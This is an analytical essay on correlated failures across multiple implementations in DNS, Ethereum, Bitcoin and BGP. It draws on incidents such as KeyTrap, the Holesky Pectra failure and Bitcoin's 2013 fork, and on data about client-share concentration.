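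The resolvers failed because they followed the standard faithfully. A program that gave up after a few tries would have been safe, but it would have failed a strict conformance test. Ordinary differential testing would not have exposed the problem, because the resolvers all eventually and correctly found the signatures invalid. Testers would have had to compare how long the resolvers took to process an input that no honest domain would send.

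The requirement to try every key dates from 1999, and BIND had followed it since August 2000. Some engineers had worried about keys with the same tag, and a student had looked for a way to exploit them, but nobody had demonstrated a serious attack. Many independent teams had worked with the requirement for more than two decades without discovering the flaw.

The teams also made the same choice where the standard left them free. It does not make clear how many of a domain's key fingerprints (the DS records described earlier) a resolver must compare with the domain's keys. Every resolver that Heftrig and colleagues tested compared all of them, which allowed a similar attack with 1,357 fingerprints and 1,357 keys. The developers may have carried over a habit from the rules for signatures.

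### Repairing KeyTrap by departing from the standard

The researchers told vendors about KeyTrap in November 2023, and 31 developers, operators and IETF experts worked on fixes in a private channel. The obvious fix was to limit the number of failed checks. Akamai allowed 32 per lookup, Unbound 16 and BIND none. The researchers defeated Akamai's limit by spreading the work over many lookups that each stayed within it.

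BIND's stricter rule stopped the attack that used signatures but not the one that used fingerprints. At ten attack queries a second, the repaired BIND still lost more than 72% of ordinary queries. Akamai then refused replies with more than four keys under one tag. The researchers responded with 313 small sets of records, each with a valid signature, so the resolver had many signatures to check but no failures to count.

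Akamai produced the first repair that withstood every version of the attack. It allowed four keys per tag and 16 failures, and limited the total number of checks to eight when a query asked for every type of record under a name. The other vendors prepared variations of it for release in early 2024. Having several teams helped at this stage because their different repairs gave the researchers several designs to attack.

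All the repairs break the standard in some respect, because they stop before trying everything it requires. This should rarely affect honest domains. Among a million popular domains, the researchers found only two with keys that shared a tag, and neither had more than two such keys. After the repairs, one attack query to Unbound could still use as much processing as eight ordinary queries. Heftrig and colleagues concluded that preventing the attacks completely would require revising the DNSSEC standards. Operators could also have turned off signature checks, but that would have exposed their users to forged records.

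### Three clients without the right address

The Holesky failure began with an omission. Validators deposit ether in the deposit contract, a program stored on the blockchain. *EIP-6110* (Kalinin, Ryan and Davies, 2022) proposed that execution clients read new deposits from the contract's log and list them in each block. A client therefore needs the contract's address, which differs between networks.

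The proposal gave the address only for the main network, according to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses*, and the developers could not check the setting across clients. Besu used the main network's address whenever it had no other. Geth's developers report in the Ethereum Foundation's *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports* that they had not set an address for Holesky. Either way, the client would detect no deposits on Holesky and would accept a block that left one out. The two teams had made slightly different mistakes with the same result, so comparing Geth with Besu would have shown them in agreement.

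Holesky was due to switch to the new rules, an upgrade called Pectra, at 21:55 UTC on 24 February 2025 (ChainSafe, *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective*). Shortly afterwards, a validator proposed an invalid block. Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted it. Erigon and Reth worked correctly and followed a different chain, according to EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025). Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that a supermajority of the network ran one of the three faulty clients and voted for the invalid block. The checkpoint that included the block became justified, and Holesky stopped reaching finality.

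The thresholds described earlier apply to the share of validators that have the same fault, which can be much larger than the share of any one client. Suppose that Geth, Nethermind and Besu had each had 25% of the stake, and Erigon and Reth 12.5% each. Every client would have been below the lowest threshold, one third, and the network would have looked healthy on a chart of client shares. But the three faulty clients would together have had 75% of the stake, enough to make an invalid chain final. The chart could not have revealed this before the upgrade, because client shares don't show which clients had the right address.

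Blockworks Research's *Pectra hits a snag* drew the opposite lesson, that Erigon and Reth's success showed the importance of client diversity. This is partly right. The two clients gave the network a valid chain to return to, and their disagreement with the others made the fault visible, so developers found its cause within an hour. However, too few validators ran Erigon and Reth for Holesky to keep reaching finality.

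### Why a quick fix took two weeks to work

The developers soon released corrected clients, but by then many validators had voted for the invalid chain, and they could not simply switch to the valid one without risking slashing. EthStaker, a group that supports people who run validators, at first told operators to leave their slashing protection on, but on 28 February it told them to remove it. The plan in *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes* was to get the valid chain producing 75% of its blocks and then to organise mass slashings. At the time, the valid chain was producing between four and eight of the 32 blocks in an epoch. The organisers could ask operators to accept slashing because Holesky's ether has no value.

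Nodes that restarted also had trouble finding the valid chain. A consensus client that is catching up does not check transactions at first, and relies on votes instead. Once it sees a justified checkpoint, it ignores any block that does not descend from that checkpoint. On Holesky, the votes and the checkpoint both led to the invalid chain. Lighthouse's developers had to add a setting to reject one particular block and everything built on it. Even then, most of the nodes a Lighthouse node could connect to offered the invalid chain.

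The lack of finality also caused problems because clients normally use it to discard old data and abandoned branches. Lighthouse's disk use rose from tens of gigabytes to more than a terabyte on some machines, and Grandine often ran out of memory. Prysm's code for catching up treated a long run of empty slots as a sign that a branch was dead, but the valid chain now had runs of more than 2,000 empty slots.

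Grandine's developers wrote that they had never tested such a long period without finality, and Nimbus's developers wrote that such tests had only ever happened by accident. So the consensus teams also had a common gap in their testing, although it did not affect every client equally. Nimbus had no unusual growth in memory or disk use. Besu's developers ran five consensus clients, all of which had problems at some point. They kept their validators running by connecting them to whichever nodes worked, including some that belonged to other teams.

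The Ethereum Foundation's *Path forward for Holesky* put participation at roughly 35–50% and expected finality no earlier than 28 March. Finality returned sooner, at epoch 119,090, according to EtherWorld's *How Holesky Finally Reached Stability*. That was 3,122 epochs, or just under 14 days, after the upgrade. But about a million validators had been slashed or had left, and the Ethereum Foundation's *Holesky path forward* calculated that the exit queue would take until June 2026 to clear. In the meantime, nobody could use Holesky to test one of the upgrade's main features, which merges several validators into one.

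A related fault appeared on Sepolia, another test network, nine days after the Holesky upgrade. *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* (Beiko, 2025) reports that many execution clients could not put transactions into blocks. The log of Sepolia's special deposit contract contained 32-byte entries. Geth expected every entry to have 576 bytes, so it treated the short ones as errors and produced empty blocks. Validators installed a fix about six and a half hours after Sepolia's upgrade. The Lodestar team had installed the corrected Geth on one node an hour or two early. Because most of the network still had the fault, that node missed its blocks until the team went back to the faulty version.

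### One library inside several programs

Teams that write their own clients still use other people's libraries for common tasks. One of these libraries is libp2p, which handles networking and has versions in several programming languages. It includes code for gossipsub, Ethereum's message-passing protocol. The flaw that the Ethereum Foundation found using AI agents was in the Rust version of this code, not in the protocol itself.

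A gossipsub node can tell a neighbour to stop exchanging certain messages with it and to wait for some time before trying again. OSV's security advisory *libp2p-gossipsub* (2026) explains how an attacker could use this waiting time to crash a program. For example, suppose the program's clock can count only to 100 and now stands at 28. The attacker asks for a wait of 71, which the program accepts because it ends at 99. About a minute later, during routine maintenance, the program adds a safety margin of 2 to the stored time. The result, 101, exceeds the clock's limit, and the program crashes. In the real library, the limit was a 19-digit number, and the attacker had to choose a waiting time just below it.

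An attacker needed only an ordinary connection to the node and could repeat the crash after each restart. An earlier advisory, OSV's *Gossipsub PRUNE.backoff Duration Overflow* (2026), dated 18 March, had described a similar overflow. The fix for that overflow checked the first addition but not the second, which version 0.49.4 of the library fixed as well. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34219* (2026), the official record of the later flaw, includes a 31 March assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation.

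Neither the advisory nor the Foundation's account names the clients that were exposed. Lighthouse and Grandine are most likely to have been exposed because they are the two established consensus clients written in Rust, but either team may have used a modified copy of the library or already blocked the dangerous value elsewhere. Prysm, Teku, Nimbus and Lodestar use other languages, so they probably did not contain this code. If Lighthouse was exposed, its large share of the network could have let an attacker stop finality, and any Grandine nodes with the same code would have been vulnerable to the same attack.

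Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation's AI Agents Found a Real Validator Bug* reports that an operator's validator could stay offline until somebody restarted it. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) explains how the Foundation's security team worked. Some agents proposed specific ways a piece of code might fail, and others tried to produce the failure. The team accepted a candidate only if somebody else could reproduce it against the real code, and a person made the final decision. Most candidates were wrong, duplicates or out of scope. For example, some crashes happened only in a test version of the program, and others needed a value that no attacker could send.

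This kind of search suits shared libraries well, because one repair can protect several clients. But Baxevanis found that agents working alone were poor at finding bugs that arise from a sequence of individually valid steps. He also withheld the team's success rates, so when a search finds nothing, outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly it covered the code.

### Looking for shared causes in advance

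Counting software brands would not have predicted these three failures. Finding a flaw like KeyTrap requires reviewing the specification itself and assuming that the other side is hostile. The IETF's requirement for two interoperable implementations could not have caught it, because DNSSEC had many. Reviewers would have had to ask how much work a permitted message could cause at most, and to consider the rules for keys and signatures together. Each rule alone makes the work grow in proportion to the attacker's data, but combined they make it grow with the number of keys times the number of signatures.

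An omission like the one on Holesky calls for tests that compare the configuration of different clients. The Ethereum Foundation's *Spec*, a file of constants for testing the deposit rules, contains the main network's address, so a client configured with only that address could pass tests based on the file. Ferrin (2025), in *EIP-7910*, proposed a standard query, eth_config, that returns a client's current settings and those for the next upgrade. The Ethereum Foundation's *Testing eth_config* (2025) says its purpose is to prevent another Holesky incident. The Ethereum Foundation's *eth_config* describes a test that compares a client's reply with the expected values for its network. The Ethereum Foundation's *Pectra manual review* also records checks of contract addresses in each client's code.

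Besu's developers suggested that execution clients work towards a common configuration file. This would prevent one team from forgetting an address that another had remembered, but a wrong address in the file would reach every client, as a wrong entry in the root zone reaches every root server. They also suggested that a client should refuse to run when a setting is missing, which does not have this drawback. With that check, Geth and Besu would have stopped on Holesky before they could accept an invalid block, and operators would have known why.

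Because programs can share code, there should be an inventory of the libraries and versions inside each one. With that inventory, the Foundation could have immediately matched the gossipsub advisory to the exposed clients and added up their shares of the stake. Product names don't reliably show which code a program uses. Among the DNS programs that Heftrig and colleagues examined, for example, delv used BIND's code for checking signatures, and stubby relied on a separate library, getdns.

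After Holesky, Besu's developers began reviewing the outside libraries used to decide which blocks are valid, and replacing them with code they control. This removes a cause of joint failure, but the new code will have fewer users to find its bugs. Replacing a library is most worthwhile where its failure would affect several large clients at once, and the developers need the inventory to know where that is the case.

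## When is one implementation safer than several?

Every extra implementation has bugs of its own, and some engineers think those bugs outweigh the protection that diversity gives. They argued this in December 2014 in *knot-dns*, a thread on a mailing list for DNS operators. Dobbins (2014), who worked for the network security company Arbor, wrote that staff of average ability could not secure one platform and would do worse with several. He pointed to about 27 million resolvers that anyone could misuse, and to organisations that kept their passwords in a plain text file. He called software monoculture "noise" compared with such problems.

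Florian Weimer's objection applies to skilled staff too. Weimer (2014) wrote that an operator who aims for diversity gets "the union of all bugs, not the intersection". Someone who runs BIND and Unbound has to worry about every bug in either program, not just the bugs they share. Weimer added that bugs in separately written programs are somewhat correlated, which limits even the gain in resilience.

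David Conrad, a veteran DNS engineer, defended diversity for critical services such as root servers. Conrad (2014) wrote that "a monoculture invites catastrophic failure", thinking of a "packet of death" like the fatal query described earlier. He accepted Weimer's point in the sense that every bug may affect some part of a mixed system, but replied that no single bug will affect all of it.

A newly disclosed flaw in resolvers provided evidence for both Weimer and Conrad. Conrad had so far counted BIND 9, Unbound and PowerDNS Recursor as vulnerable, and Nominum, dnsmasq, djbdns and BIND 8 as safe. An operator who picked one of these seven programs at random had a 3 in 7 chance, or 43%, of picking a vulnerable one. An operator who picked two had 21 possible pairs. Fifteen of them include at least one vulnerable program, so the chance of some trouble rises to 71%, consistent with Weimer's argument.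 Only three consist of two vulnerable programs, so the chance of losing everything falls to 14%, consistent with Conrad's. Operators didn't pick at random, and the vulnerable programs were among the most popular, so 14% is probably too low.

### Secrets and availability

Which percentage matters depends on what the operator has to protect. A lookup service keeps working as long as either program does, so its operator should care most about the 14%. But suppose the flaw had leaked a server's memory instead of stopping the server, and every server held a copy of the same private key. An attacker could then steal the key by breaking into any one server, so the relevant figure would be 71%. The operator would have been safer with one program, at 43%.

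By this test, root servers are well suited to diversity. They publish a public file and don't need the key that signs it, so a break-in at one of them would reveal little. The attacker could still send false replies to resolvers that don't check signatures. An operator who holds secrets can reduce the problem by giving each program its own key, so that a thief who breaks into one program gets only that key, which the operator can then revoke.

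The risk also depends on how the operator combines the programs. Weimer warned against putting different programs behind a single public address. A resolver remembers whether a server supports EDNS, an extension that allows larger DNS messages. If two programs at the same address handle EDNS differently, what the resolver learned from one will be wrong for the other. Conrad answered that the operator should replace whichever program breaks the standard. The root mostly avoids this problem because its letters have separate addresses, though B-Root and K-Root each mix programs under one letter.

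Dobbins also suggested that vendors could automatically generate several versions of a program, as malware writers do. This might stop an attack that relies on the exact layout of the code in memory, but it would not help against a mistake in the logic, because every version would reproduce it. One participant on NANOG, a mailing list for North American network operators, said they stayed with BIND because an update took only an archive and a script, but conceded that two products together would probably have higher uptime.

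### Why Bitcoin's designer wanted only one implementation

Bitcoin nodes have to agree on whether each block is valid, whereas DNS servers can give slightly different replies without harming anyone. Bitcoin nodes follow the valid chain with the most mining behind it, as Ethereum nodes did before 2022. If some nodes accept a block that others reject, the two groups keep different records of who owns what.

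Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous designer, opposed a second implementation. Nakamoto explained why in the forum thread *Transactions and Scripts*, in an exchange that crypto.news' *Bcoin* (2017) dates to 2010. Gavin Andresen, another developer, had said that Bitcoin's small scripting language would make a second compatible program harder to write. Nakamoto answered that a second implementation "would be a menace to the network" because nodes had to get "exactly identical results in lockstep". Nakamoto added that it would be a maintenance burden, and that because the majority version prevails in any disagreement, the result could be "pretty ugly for the minority version". Andresen replied that somebody would write a rival version or alter the existing code anyway.

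Nakamoto's warning about minorities implies that Bitcoin's incentives are nearly the reverse of those in Ethereum, where a bug costs users of the largest client the most. Users of a small Bitcoin implementation are stuck on the losing chain if it wrongly rejects a block. They are also on the losing chain, until people intervene, if the large implementation wrongly accepts a block that theirs correctly rejects.

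### How a database setting became a rule

Bitcoin's first serious split on record was between two versions of the same program. In March 2013 a miner produced a block that version 0.8 accepted and many older copies rejected. The older versions stored their data with Berkeley DB, a database library that has to lock each part of a file before changing it, and Bitcoin's developers had set a maximum of 10,000 locks. According to Bitcoin Magazine, the block changed the status of more than 5,000 transactions and needed more locks than the maximum allowed. Version 0.8 used a different library, LevelDB, which had no such limit.

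Miners with about 60% of the computing power were on the 0.8 chain, so the split would not end by itself. *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013) explains how people ended it. Nodes running 0.8 could accept either chain, but older versions could accept only the one without the large block. If most miners moved to that chain, every node would end up on it. The operators of two mining pools, BTC Guild and Slush, went back to version 0.7, although this cost them a lot of money. Exchanges suspended deposits in the meantime. One person spent the same bitcoins twice, apparently as an experiment.

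Nobody had decided that a block could need at most 10,000 locks. The developers had considered block size, and the largest permitted blocks had worked on the test network, but they did not realise that a smaller block could need more locks. Andresen concluded that the setting had "implicitly" become a rule about which blocks were valid.

This can happen whenever the code serves as the specification. With a written specification, developers can compare the program with the text and call any difference a bug. Without one, the only test of a block is whether other people's nodes accept it, so any limit in the common program becomes a rule, even if nobody knows about it. A second team could have copied every validity check in Bitcoin's source code and still missed this limit, because it came from a library's configuration. Choosing a better library would have caused the split. Tolerated bugs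 in TLS servers spread in a similar way, but a TLS client that doesn't reproduce them only loses a connection.

The developers then made the accidental limit a deliberate, temporary rule to give people time to update. For two months, version 0.8.1 rejected blocks that would probably need more than 10,000 locks. On 16 August 2013 the network accepted a block that unpatched nodes could not process, and those nodes could no longer follow the chain.

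The episode supports Nakamoto's worry about disagreement, but it also weakens the case for a single implementation. A network has to update its software, and during an update its nodes run two different programs. Andresen thought that even two copies of version 0.7.2 could have disagreed about a block, because the number of locks also depended on how each node had arranged its data on disk. Nodes running identical code can reach different results if those results depend on anything outside the data they share.

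### When the smaller implementation is wrong

btcd is a separately written Bitcoin implementation. Its failures in 2022 are closer to what Nakamoto had predicted. On 9 October a developer known as Burak created a transaction that required 998 signatures out of a possible 999. Bitcoin had once limited scripts to 10,000 bytes, but, as an answer on Bitcoin Stack Exchange explains, an upgrade called taproot had removed this limit for the new kind of transaction in November 2021. btcd's code for reading blocks still refused any item above 11,000 bytes. An error log on GitHub (2022) records one of 33,970 bytes.

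Bitcoin Core, the program most nodes run, accepted the block. btcd nodes could not read it and reported recent payments as unconfirmed. LND, a program for making faster Bitcoin payments over the Lightning network, uses btcd's code as a library, so it had the same fault. Lightning users have to watch the chain in case the person they trade with publishes an out-of-date balance, and a program that cannot read new blocks may miss this. Bitcoin Optech (2022), a technical newsletter, warned that LND users might be open to attack until they updated, though an attacker would also have had to risk money.

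A developer quickly released a fix. On 1 November Burak exploited another limit in btcd, this time on purpose, with a transaction containing 500,001 pieces of data. Miners would normally have left it out, but Bitcoin Magazine (2022) reports that he attached an especially high fee and the mining pool F2Pool included it.

The taproot rules were public, so the October failure was an ordinary programming error, and a test with an oversized transaction would have exposed it. The damage was limited to btcd and LND, as one would expect when a small implementation fails. Bitcoin as a whole continued normally, but the people who had chosen the alternative software were worse off.

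### When the dominant implementation is wrong

Bitcoin Core's worst known bug of this kind entered the program in March 2017, with version 0.14. To make the program faster, its developers had removed a check that stopped a single transaction from spending the same coins twice. A second check, run later, was supposed to catch such transactions, and in 0.14 it did so by crashing the node. The developers changed that check in version 0.15, and some of these transactions could then get through. A miner could have used one to create bitcoins out of nothing.

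An anonymous reporter told the developers about the crash on 17 September 2018. Less than three hours later, Matt Corallo noticed that the bug could also be used to create new coins, according to Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018). The team published a fix the next day but mentioned only the crash, so that miners could update before attackers learned the rest. Somebody posted the full details on a public forum on 20 September.

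Nobody exploited the bug on the main network, according to Bitcoin Optech, but somebody did on the test network. Nodes running 0.14 crashed, while nodes running the later faulty versions accepted coins that their owner had already spent. When miners produced a longer valid chain, those nodes tried to switch to it but could not undo the double spend, so their operators had to repair them by hand.

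If this had happened on the main network, lockstep would have made it worse, because nearly all nodes would have accepted the new coins as genuine. Even one independent node could have raised an alarm by rejecting the block. In his 2013 post-mortem, Andresen had already described a cautious way to do this, which he credited to Michael Gronager. A merchant or an exchange runs the new program behind a node running the majority version. The majority node keeps the merchant on the same chain as everyone else, and if the two disagree, the merchant knows to stop accepting payments.

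### Is Bitcoin Knots independent?

Bitcoin Knots, the most widely used alternative to Core, gained users during a dispute in 2025. Core's developers planned to let blocks carry much more data unrelated to payments, and Fortune (2025) reports that opponents of the plan promoted Knots. The change affected which transactions a node passes on but not which blocks it accepts, so Core and Knots nodes could apply different relay rules and still follow the same chain.

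Bitnodes' *Network Snapshot* (2026) covers 25,034 reachable nodes on 23 February 2026. Two versions of Knots were among the ten most common programs and together had 9.6% of the nodes, so Knots' total share was at least 9.6%. An undated count in Coin Dance's *Bitcoin Nodes Summary* lists 1,884 Knots nodes out of 18,582, or 10.1%. These are shares of nodes, not of miners' computing power.

Knots' developer starts from Core's code, so Knots is not independent in the way that btcd is. The names its nodes announce contain Core's version numbers, and in 2018 it had the same duplicate-spending bug, according to Arch Linux's *CVE-2018-17144 log*. Knots gives users a choice of policy and protects them if Core's developers make a bad change that Knots leaves out, but it doesn't protect them against a bug in code that both programs contain. By Coin Dance's figures, such a bug would reach 99.8% of nodes,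 and only 19 nodes ran btcd.

### Writing Bitcoin's rules down

Toby Sharp, an independent developer, is trying to remove the need to depend on Core's code. Sharp (2026) observes in *Hornet Node* that Bitcoin's rules "have never existed as a standalone specification". Hornet Node is a new Bitcoin client built around such a specification. Each rule is a short function with an English sentence above it, for example that a block's timestamp must be later than the median timestamp of the 11 blocks before it. A function can only examine a block and return success or a specific error, so a database's internal limits should not affect the result. The full set of rules takes about 800 lines of code.

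Sharp reports that Hornet Node processed the main network's history in 15 minutes on a 32-core workstation, compared with 167 minutes for Core. Both ran in a mode that assumes old signatures are valid. A replay like this tests whether a client accepts the blocks that everyone else accepted. It is a much weaker test of whether the client rejects bad blocks, because the chain doesn't contain any, and Core would have passed it even with its duplicate-spending bug.

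Sharp also plans a more mathematical language for the rules, which would let someone prove that a client follows them exactly. Even a finished specification would have no authority at first. If it disagreed with Core about a block, miners and exchanges would probably stay with Core, and Sharp would have to correct the specification to match.

### When one router forwards what another rejects

Internet routing has no single record that everyone must agree on, but a disagreement between routers can still do more harm than either router's behaviour would alone. In BGP, neighbouring networks exchange routes over long-lived connections called sessions. Each route has attributes, which are labelled pieces of information about it. On 20 May 2025, a message with a corrupt attribute spread across the internet. The attribute was meant for use inside a single network, and all its data were zeros.

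Ben Cartwright-Cox, who runs the monitoring service bgp.tools, traced the consequences in *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (benjojo, 2025). Juniper's routers kept their sessions open and passed the corrupt message on, while Arista's routers reset the session it arrived on. Many large carriers use Juniper equipment, so a customer with an Arista router could lose its connection to its carrier, probably for up to ten minutes. He counted about 100 affected networks. During the incident, bgp.tools received more than 150,000 routing messages a second, up from its usual 20,000 to 30,000.

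Because Juniper's routers passed on the corrupt attribute and Arista's reset sessions when they received it, the message travelled a long way and then reset sessions far from its source. If every router had behaved like Juniper's, the attribute would have spread everywhere but no session would have dropped. With only Arista's behaviour, the first neighbour would have stopped the message, and only sessions near the source would have reset. Operators noticed the same day that Juniper's tolerance mainly protected networks that used Juniper routers. One wrote in den Otter and Stitt (2025), *BGP malformed update/attribute list*, that networks further along "might still suffer".

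Arista's behaviour followed the reset rule in the original BGP specification, mentioned earlier. Chen, Scudder and colleagues (2015), in *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages*, the IETF standard also known as RFC 7606, explain why this was a bad rule. A router that doesn't recognise an attribute can pass it on unchecked, so one faulty message may multiply before it reaches routers that examine it. Those routers then reset sessions with neighbours that did not cause the fault. The standard sets out four responses, from the most drastic to the mildest:

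| Response | What the router gives up |
|---|---|
| Session reset | the session and every route learned over it |
| Disable one address type | all routes of that type on the session, such as IPv6 |
| Treat-as-withdraw | only the routes in the faulty message |
| Attribute discard | only the faulty attribute, if it cannot affect the choice of route |

For most faulty attributes, the standard now prescribes treat-as-withdraw. Suppose a session carries 900,000 routes and a faulty message contains three. A reset removes all 900,000, while treat-as-withdraw removes only those three. Ignoring the message would be riskier, because its sender might have meant it to replace an older route that no longer works.

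The repair can make traffic circle between routers or disappear if one router inside a network removes a route and its neighbours keep it. Chen and colleagues considered this rare and less harmful than resets. A router that can't read which addresses the message concerns must still reset the session or disable the address type. In *NLRI Error handling*, Decraene and Scudder (2025) proposed an extension for such errors.

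Ten years after RFC 7606, some routers still did not follow it. In October 2025 another malformed attribute spread. It was "Only to Customer", which helps networks detect routes that have leaked to the wrong neighbours. Its value is always four bytes long. A flag tells the receiver whether the length occupies one byte or two, and in the faulty messages the flag was wrong. Qrator's *The case of mysterious BGP session resets* explains that routers therefore read the length byte, 4, and the zero byte after it as a single number, 1,024.

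INEX (2025), an Irish internet exchange, traced faulty messages seen on 24 October to old versions of BIRD, a free routing program. BIRD's developers had fixed the bug soon after releasing version 2.0.8, but some operators had not updated. A log in MICE's *v6 on rs1/rs2 fubar?* (2025) shows that a Cisco router had already received an attribute with the same impossible length on 7 October and treated the route as withdrawn. Older routers elsewhere reset the session. According to Qrator, others forwarded the faulty message or silently corrected it. The specification for this attribute explicitly requires routers to treat the route as withdrawn, so the trouble here came from software that did not follow it.

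### How Ethereum's developers keep several clients in agreement

Ethereum's clients need to agree as exactly as Bitcoin's, yet its developers encourage people to write more of them. They address Nakamoto's objection with a specification that people can run. The rules for voting and finality are written as explanatory text and short Python functions. Ethereum's developers first described the rules for transactions in mathematical notation, in the 2014 Yellow Paper, and later wrote a Python version as well.

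The developers use this code to produce shared tests. A typical test contains starting balances, a block, and the result the Python code computed. Each client team runs its own program on the same block and compares the results. The result includes a fingerprint of all accounts and stored data, so a single wrong balance makes the comparison fail. For instance, a test in which a transaction copies overlapping data would have exposed the Geth bug that turned 0, 1, 2, 3 into 0, 0, 1, 2. Somebody has to think of that case first, so developers also use differential testing with random transactions. Andresen recommended random transactions on Bitcoin's test network for the same reason after the 2013 split.

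All this takes a lot of work. For every change to the rules, developers have to write the specification, the tests and each client's code, and an upgrade has to wait for the important clients to be ready. The six consensus clients and five execution clients form 30 pairs, any of which may have its own problem. The Python code is also a shared cause of failure, because the tests will contain any mistake it contains, and a team that had understood the rule correctly might change its client to pass them.

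Shared tests also do little to check settings and speed. Clients that could pass the tests for Pectra's deposit rules still had the wrong contract address on Holesky, and Prysm handled old votes correctly in December 2025 but far too slowly. Some disagreements and failures will therefore reach the live network, and several implementations are safer than one only if the network can cope with these problems. A DNS resolver can query another server, and a router can drop a few routes without dropping the session. On Ethereum, finality stops if no chain has two thirds of the votes, so an exchange that waits for finality will not credit a deposit that later disappears.

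Bitcoin has no such pause, so both sides of a split keep confirming payments. In 2013, ending a split depended on two mining pool operators being awake and willing to lose money. Until Bitcoin has an agreed specification and thorough shared tests, giving a second implementation a large share of mining would probably add more risk than it removes. Running one as a monitor behind a Bitcoin Core node would catch some of Core's mistakes without splitting the network.

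## Why do users gather on one implementation, and what could spread them out?

A second implementation protects a network only if enough people run it. Ethereum had several working execution clients in January 2024, yet about 84% of validators used Geth.

Geth owed some of this to an early lead. In Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug*, Sigma Prime developer Mark Mackey said that Ethereum once had two main clients, Geth and Parity, with roughly equal use. By his account, somebody then exploited a flaw in Parity's wallet, a separate product, which made about 500,000 ETH permanently inaccessible. Parity's founder, Gavin Wood, later stopped work on the client, and Mackey said Geth was then the only viable option.

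A popular client tends to stay popular. People who write installation guides usually pick the client they know, so newcomers who copy the commands get the same one. Operators of a popular client are also more likely to find that someone has already solved an error they run into. Heavy use exposes bugs and slow code, so the client's good reputation may be deserved. Coinbase Cloud, which ran only Geth in January 2024, said that no other execution client met its technical requirements.

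Switching to a smaller client mostly benefits other people. Suppose a client has 31% of the stake, and a firm with 1% of the total stake moves from it to a smaller client. If 97% of validators normally vote, a crash of the larger client would have left 66% of the votes before the move, too few for finality. After the move it would leave 67%, which is just enough. Exchanges and everyone else who relies on finality would benefit, but the firm alone pays to test the new client and retrain its staff. The firm itself gains only by missing fewer rewards if the larger client crashes, which may never happen.

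An operator has a much stronger selfish reason to leave a client that holds more than two thirds of the stake, because the client's users could be trapped on an invalid chain. Operators who consider only their own losses may therefore stop leaving once the share falls below two thirds, even though it would have to fall much further before the network could survive a crash of the client.

### Prysm, Geth and Lighthouse

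More than 68% of validators ran Prysm in early 2022, according to HackerNoon's *Ethereum's Client Diversity Problem*. Ryan and Feist published their warnings that year, and by May 2023 Prysm's share had fallen to about 33%.

Much of this change may have come from newcomers. Prysm's 68% share of about 300,000 validators in early 2022 was about 204,000, and its 33% share of about 560,000 in May 2023 was about 185,000. Its share halved, but the number of validators using it fell by only about a tenth. Some newcomers must have chosen Prysm, so more than 19,000 of its original validators must have stopped using it, but we can't tell how many from the totals. Operators choosing their first client are probably easier to influence than those who already have a working system.

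Geth's users moved faster. Within a week of Nethermind's failure in January 2024, Geth's estimated share fell from 84% to 78%. Blockworks describes this as 6% of node operators switching, but the figures are for validators, and one company can run thousands of them. Allnodes, for example, said it had moved all 23,895 of its validators to Besu. There were roughly 900,000 validators at the time, so this move could account for up to 2.7 of the six percentage points. P2P, another staking company, also moved to Besu and hoped to see Geth's share fall below 66%, which would take a further drop of more than 12 points.

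Lighthouse grew in 2025 while Prysm shrank. The best evidence comes from relays, services that pass ready-made blocks from specialist builders to the validators whose turn it is to propose. A validator's request to a relay normally names its consensus client. Data Always (2025), in *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, counted the requests that reached the relay of Flashbots, a research company:

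| Client used for the slot | 1–7 January 2025 | 7–13 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse only | 26% | 39% |
| Prysm only | 28% | 15% |
| Teku only | 10% | 8% |
| Nimbus only | 3% | 2% |
| Vouch, which hides the clients behind it | 13% | 11% |
| Vero and distributed validators | 8% | 11% |
| No request received | 12% | 14% |

Vouch and Vero let a validator query several clients. A distributed validator splits its key among several machines, and a minimum number of them must sign.

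Excluding slots for which the relay received no request, Lighthouse alone had 45% of the remaining slots in December. Data Always gives an upper limit of 69%, which counts every Vouch slot and every slot where Lighthouse was one of several clients. This overstates the danger, because a validator that needs several clients to agree does not simply follow Lighthouse. Even if every Vouch slot and every slot without a request had depended on Lighthouse alone, its share would have been 64%, just under two thirds.

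Data Always saw no meaningful rise in Lighthouse use in the two weeks after Prysm's outage on 4 December. A shift from Prysm to Lighthouse would have made the concentration worse. The outage had cost each validator little, and two weeks is a short time for a company to test and install a different client. Still, Allnodes and P2P had acted within about a week in 2024, when public pressure on Geth's users was intense. Large operators may respond more to publicity about a client's size than to an outage.

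### Why the published shares disagree

On 16 September 2026 a public dashboard showed three estimates of the most common consensus client. Adrian, a journalist at the cryptocurrency site Coinspeaker, compared them:

| Source | Largest client | How the source identifies clients |
|---|---|---|
| Blockprint | Teku, 99.83% | patterns in the blocks that validators propose |
| Miga Labs | Lighthouse, 51.32% | answers from nodes about their software |
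| Rated | Teku, 53.86% | the dashboard did not explain |

Sigma Prime's Blockprint used machine learning to recognise clients by slight differences in how they arrange the votes in a block. The Electra upgrade of 2025 changed how blocks carry votes, and Blockprint was no longer accurate afterwards. Sigma Prime had abandoned the project, but the dashboard's figures were still labelled as updated daily.

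Miga Labs runs a crawler, a program that finds nodes on the network and queries them for the client they use. It misses nodes that are behind firewalls or refuse the connection, and it can count a node twice if the node changes its identity. It also counts nodes instead of stake. Suppose 97 people each run one Lighthouse node with one validator, while a company runs 903 validators through three Teku nodes, and every validator has the same stake. A crawler that found every node would report 97% Lighthouse, although Teku would have about 90% of the stake.

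Relay data comes closer to measuring stake, because validators with more ether propose more blocks. But only the relay's operator can see this data, and it leaves out validators that don't use the relay.

The better estimates of Lighthouse's share range from 45% in the relay data to the 56% that Prysm's developers suggested, with Miga Labs' figure in between. They agree on the most important point, that Lighthouse is large enough to stop finality but too small to finalize an invalid chain alone. Rated's figure for Teku contradicts this, but it seems unlikely, because Teku would have had to grow from 8% of the relay's slots in December to more than half the stake nine months later.

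For execution clients, the dashboard relies largely on operators' reports, which cover 59.4% of the network. The people who compile these reports assume that most of the rest uses Geth. If they are wrong, the estimate of Geth's share could be off by tens of percentage points.

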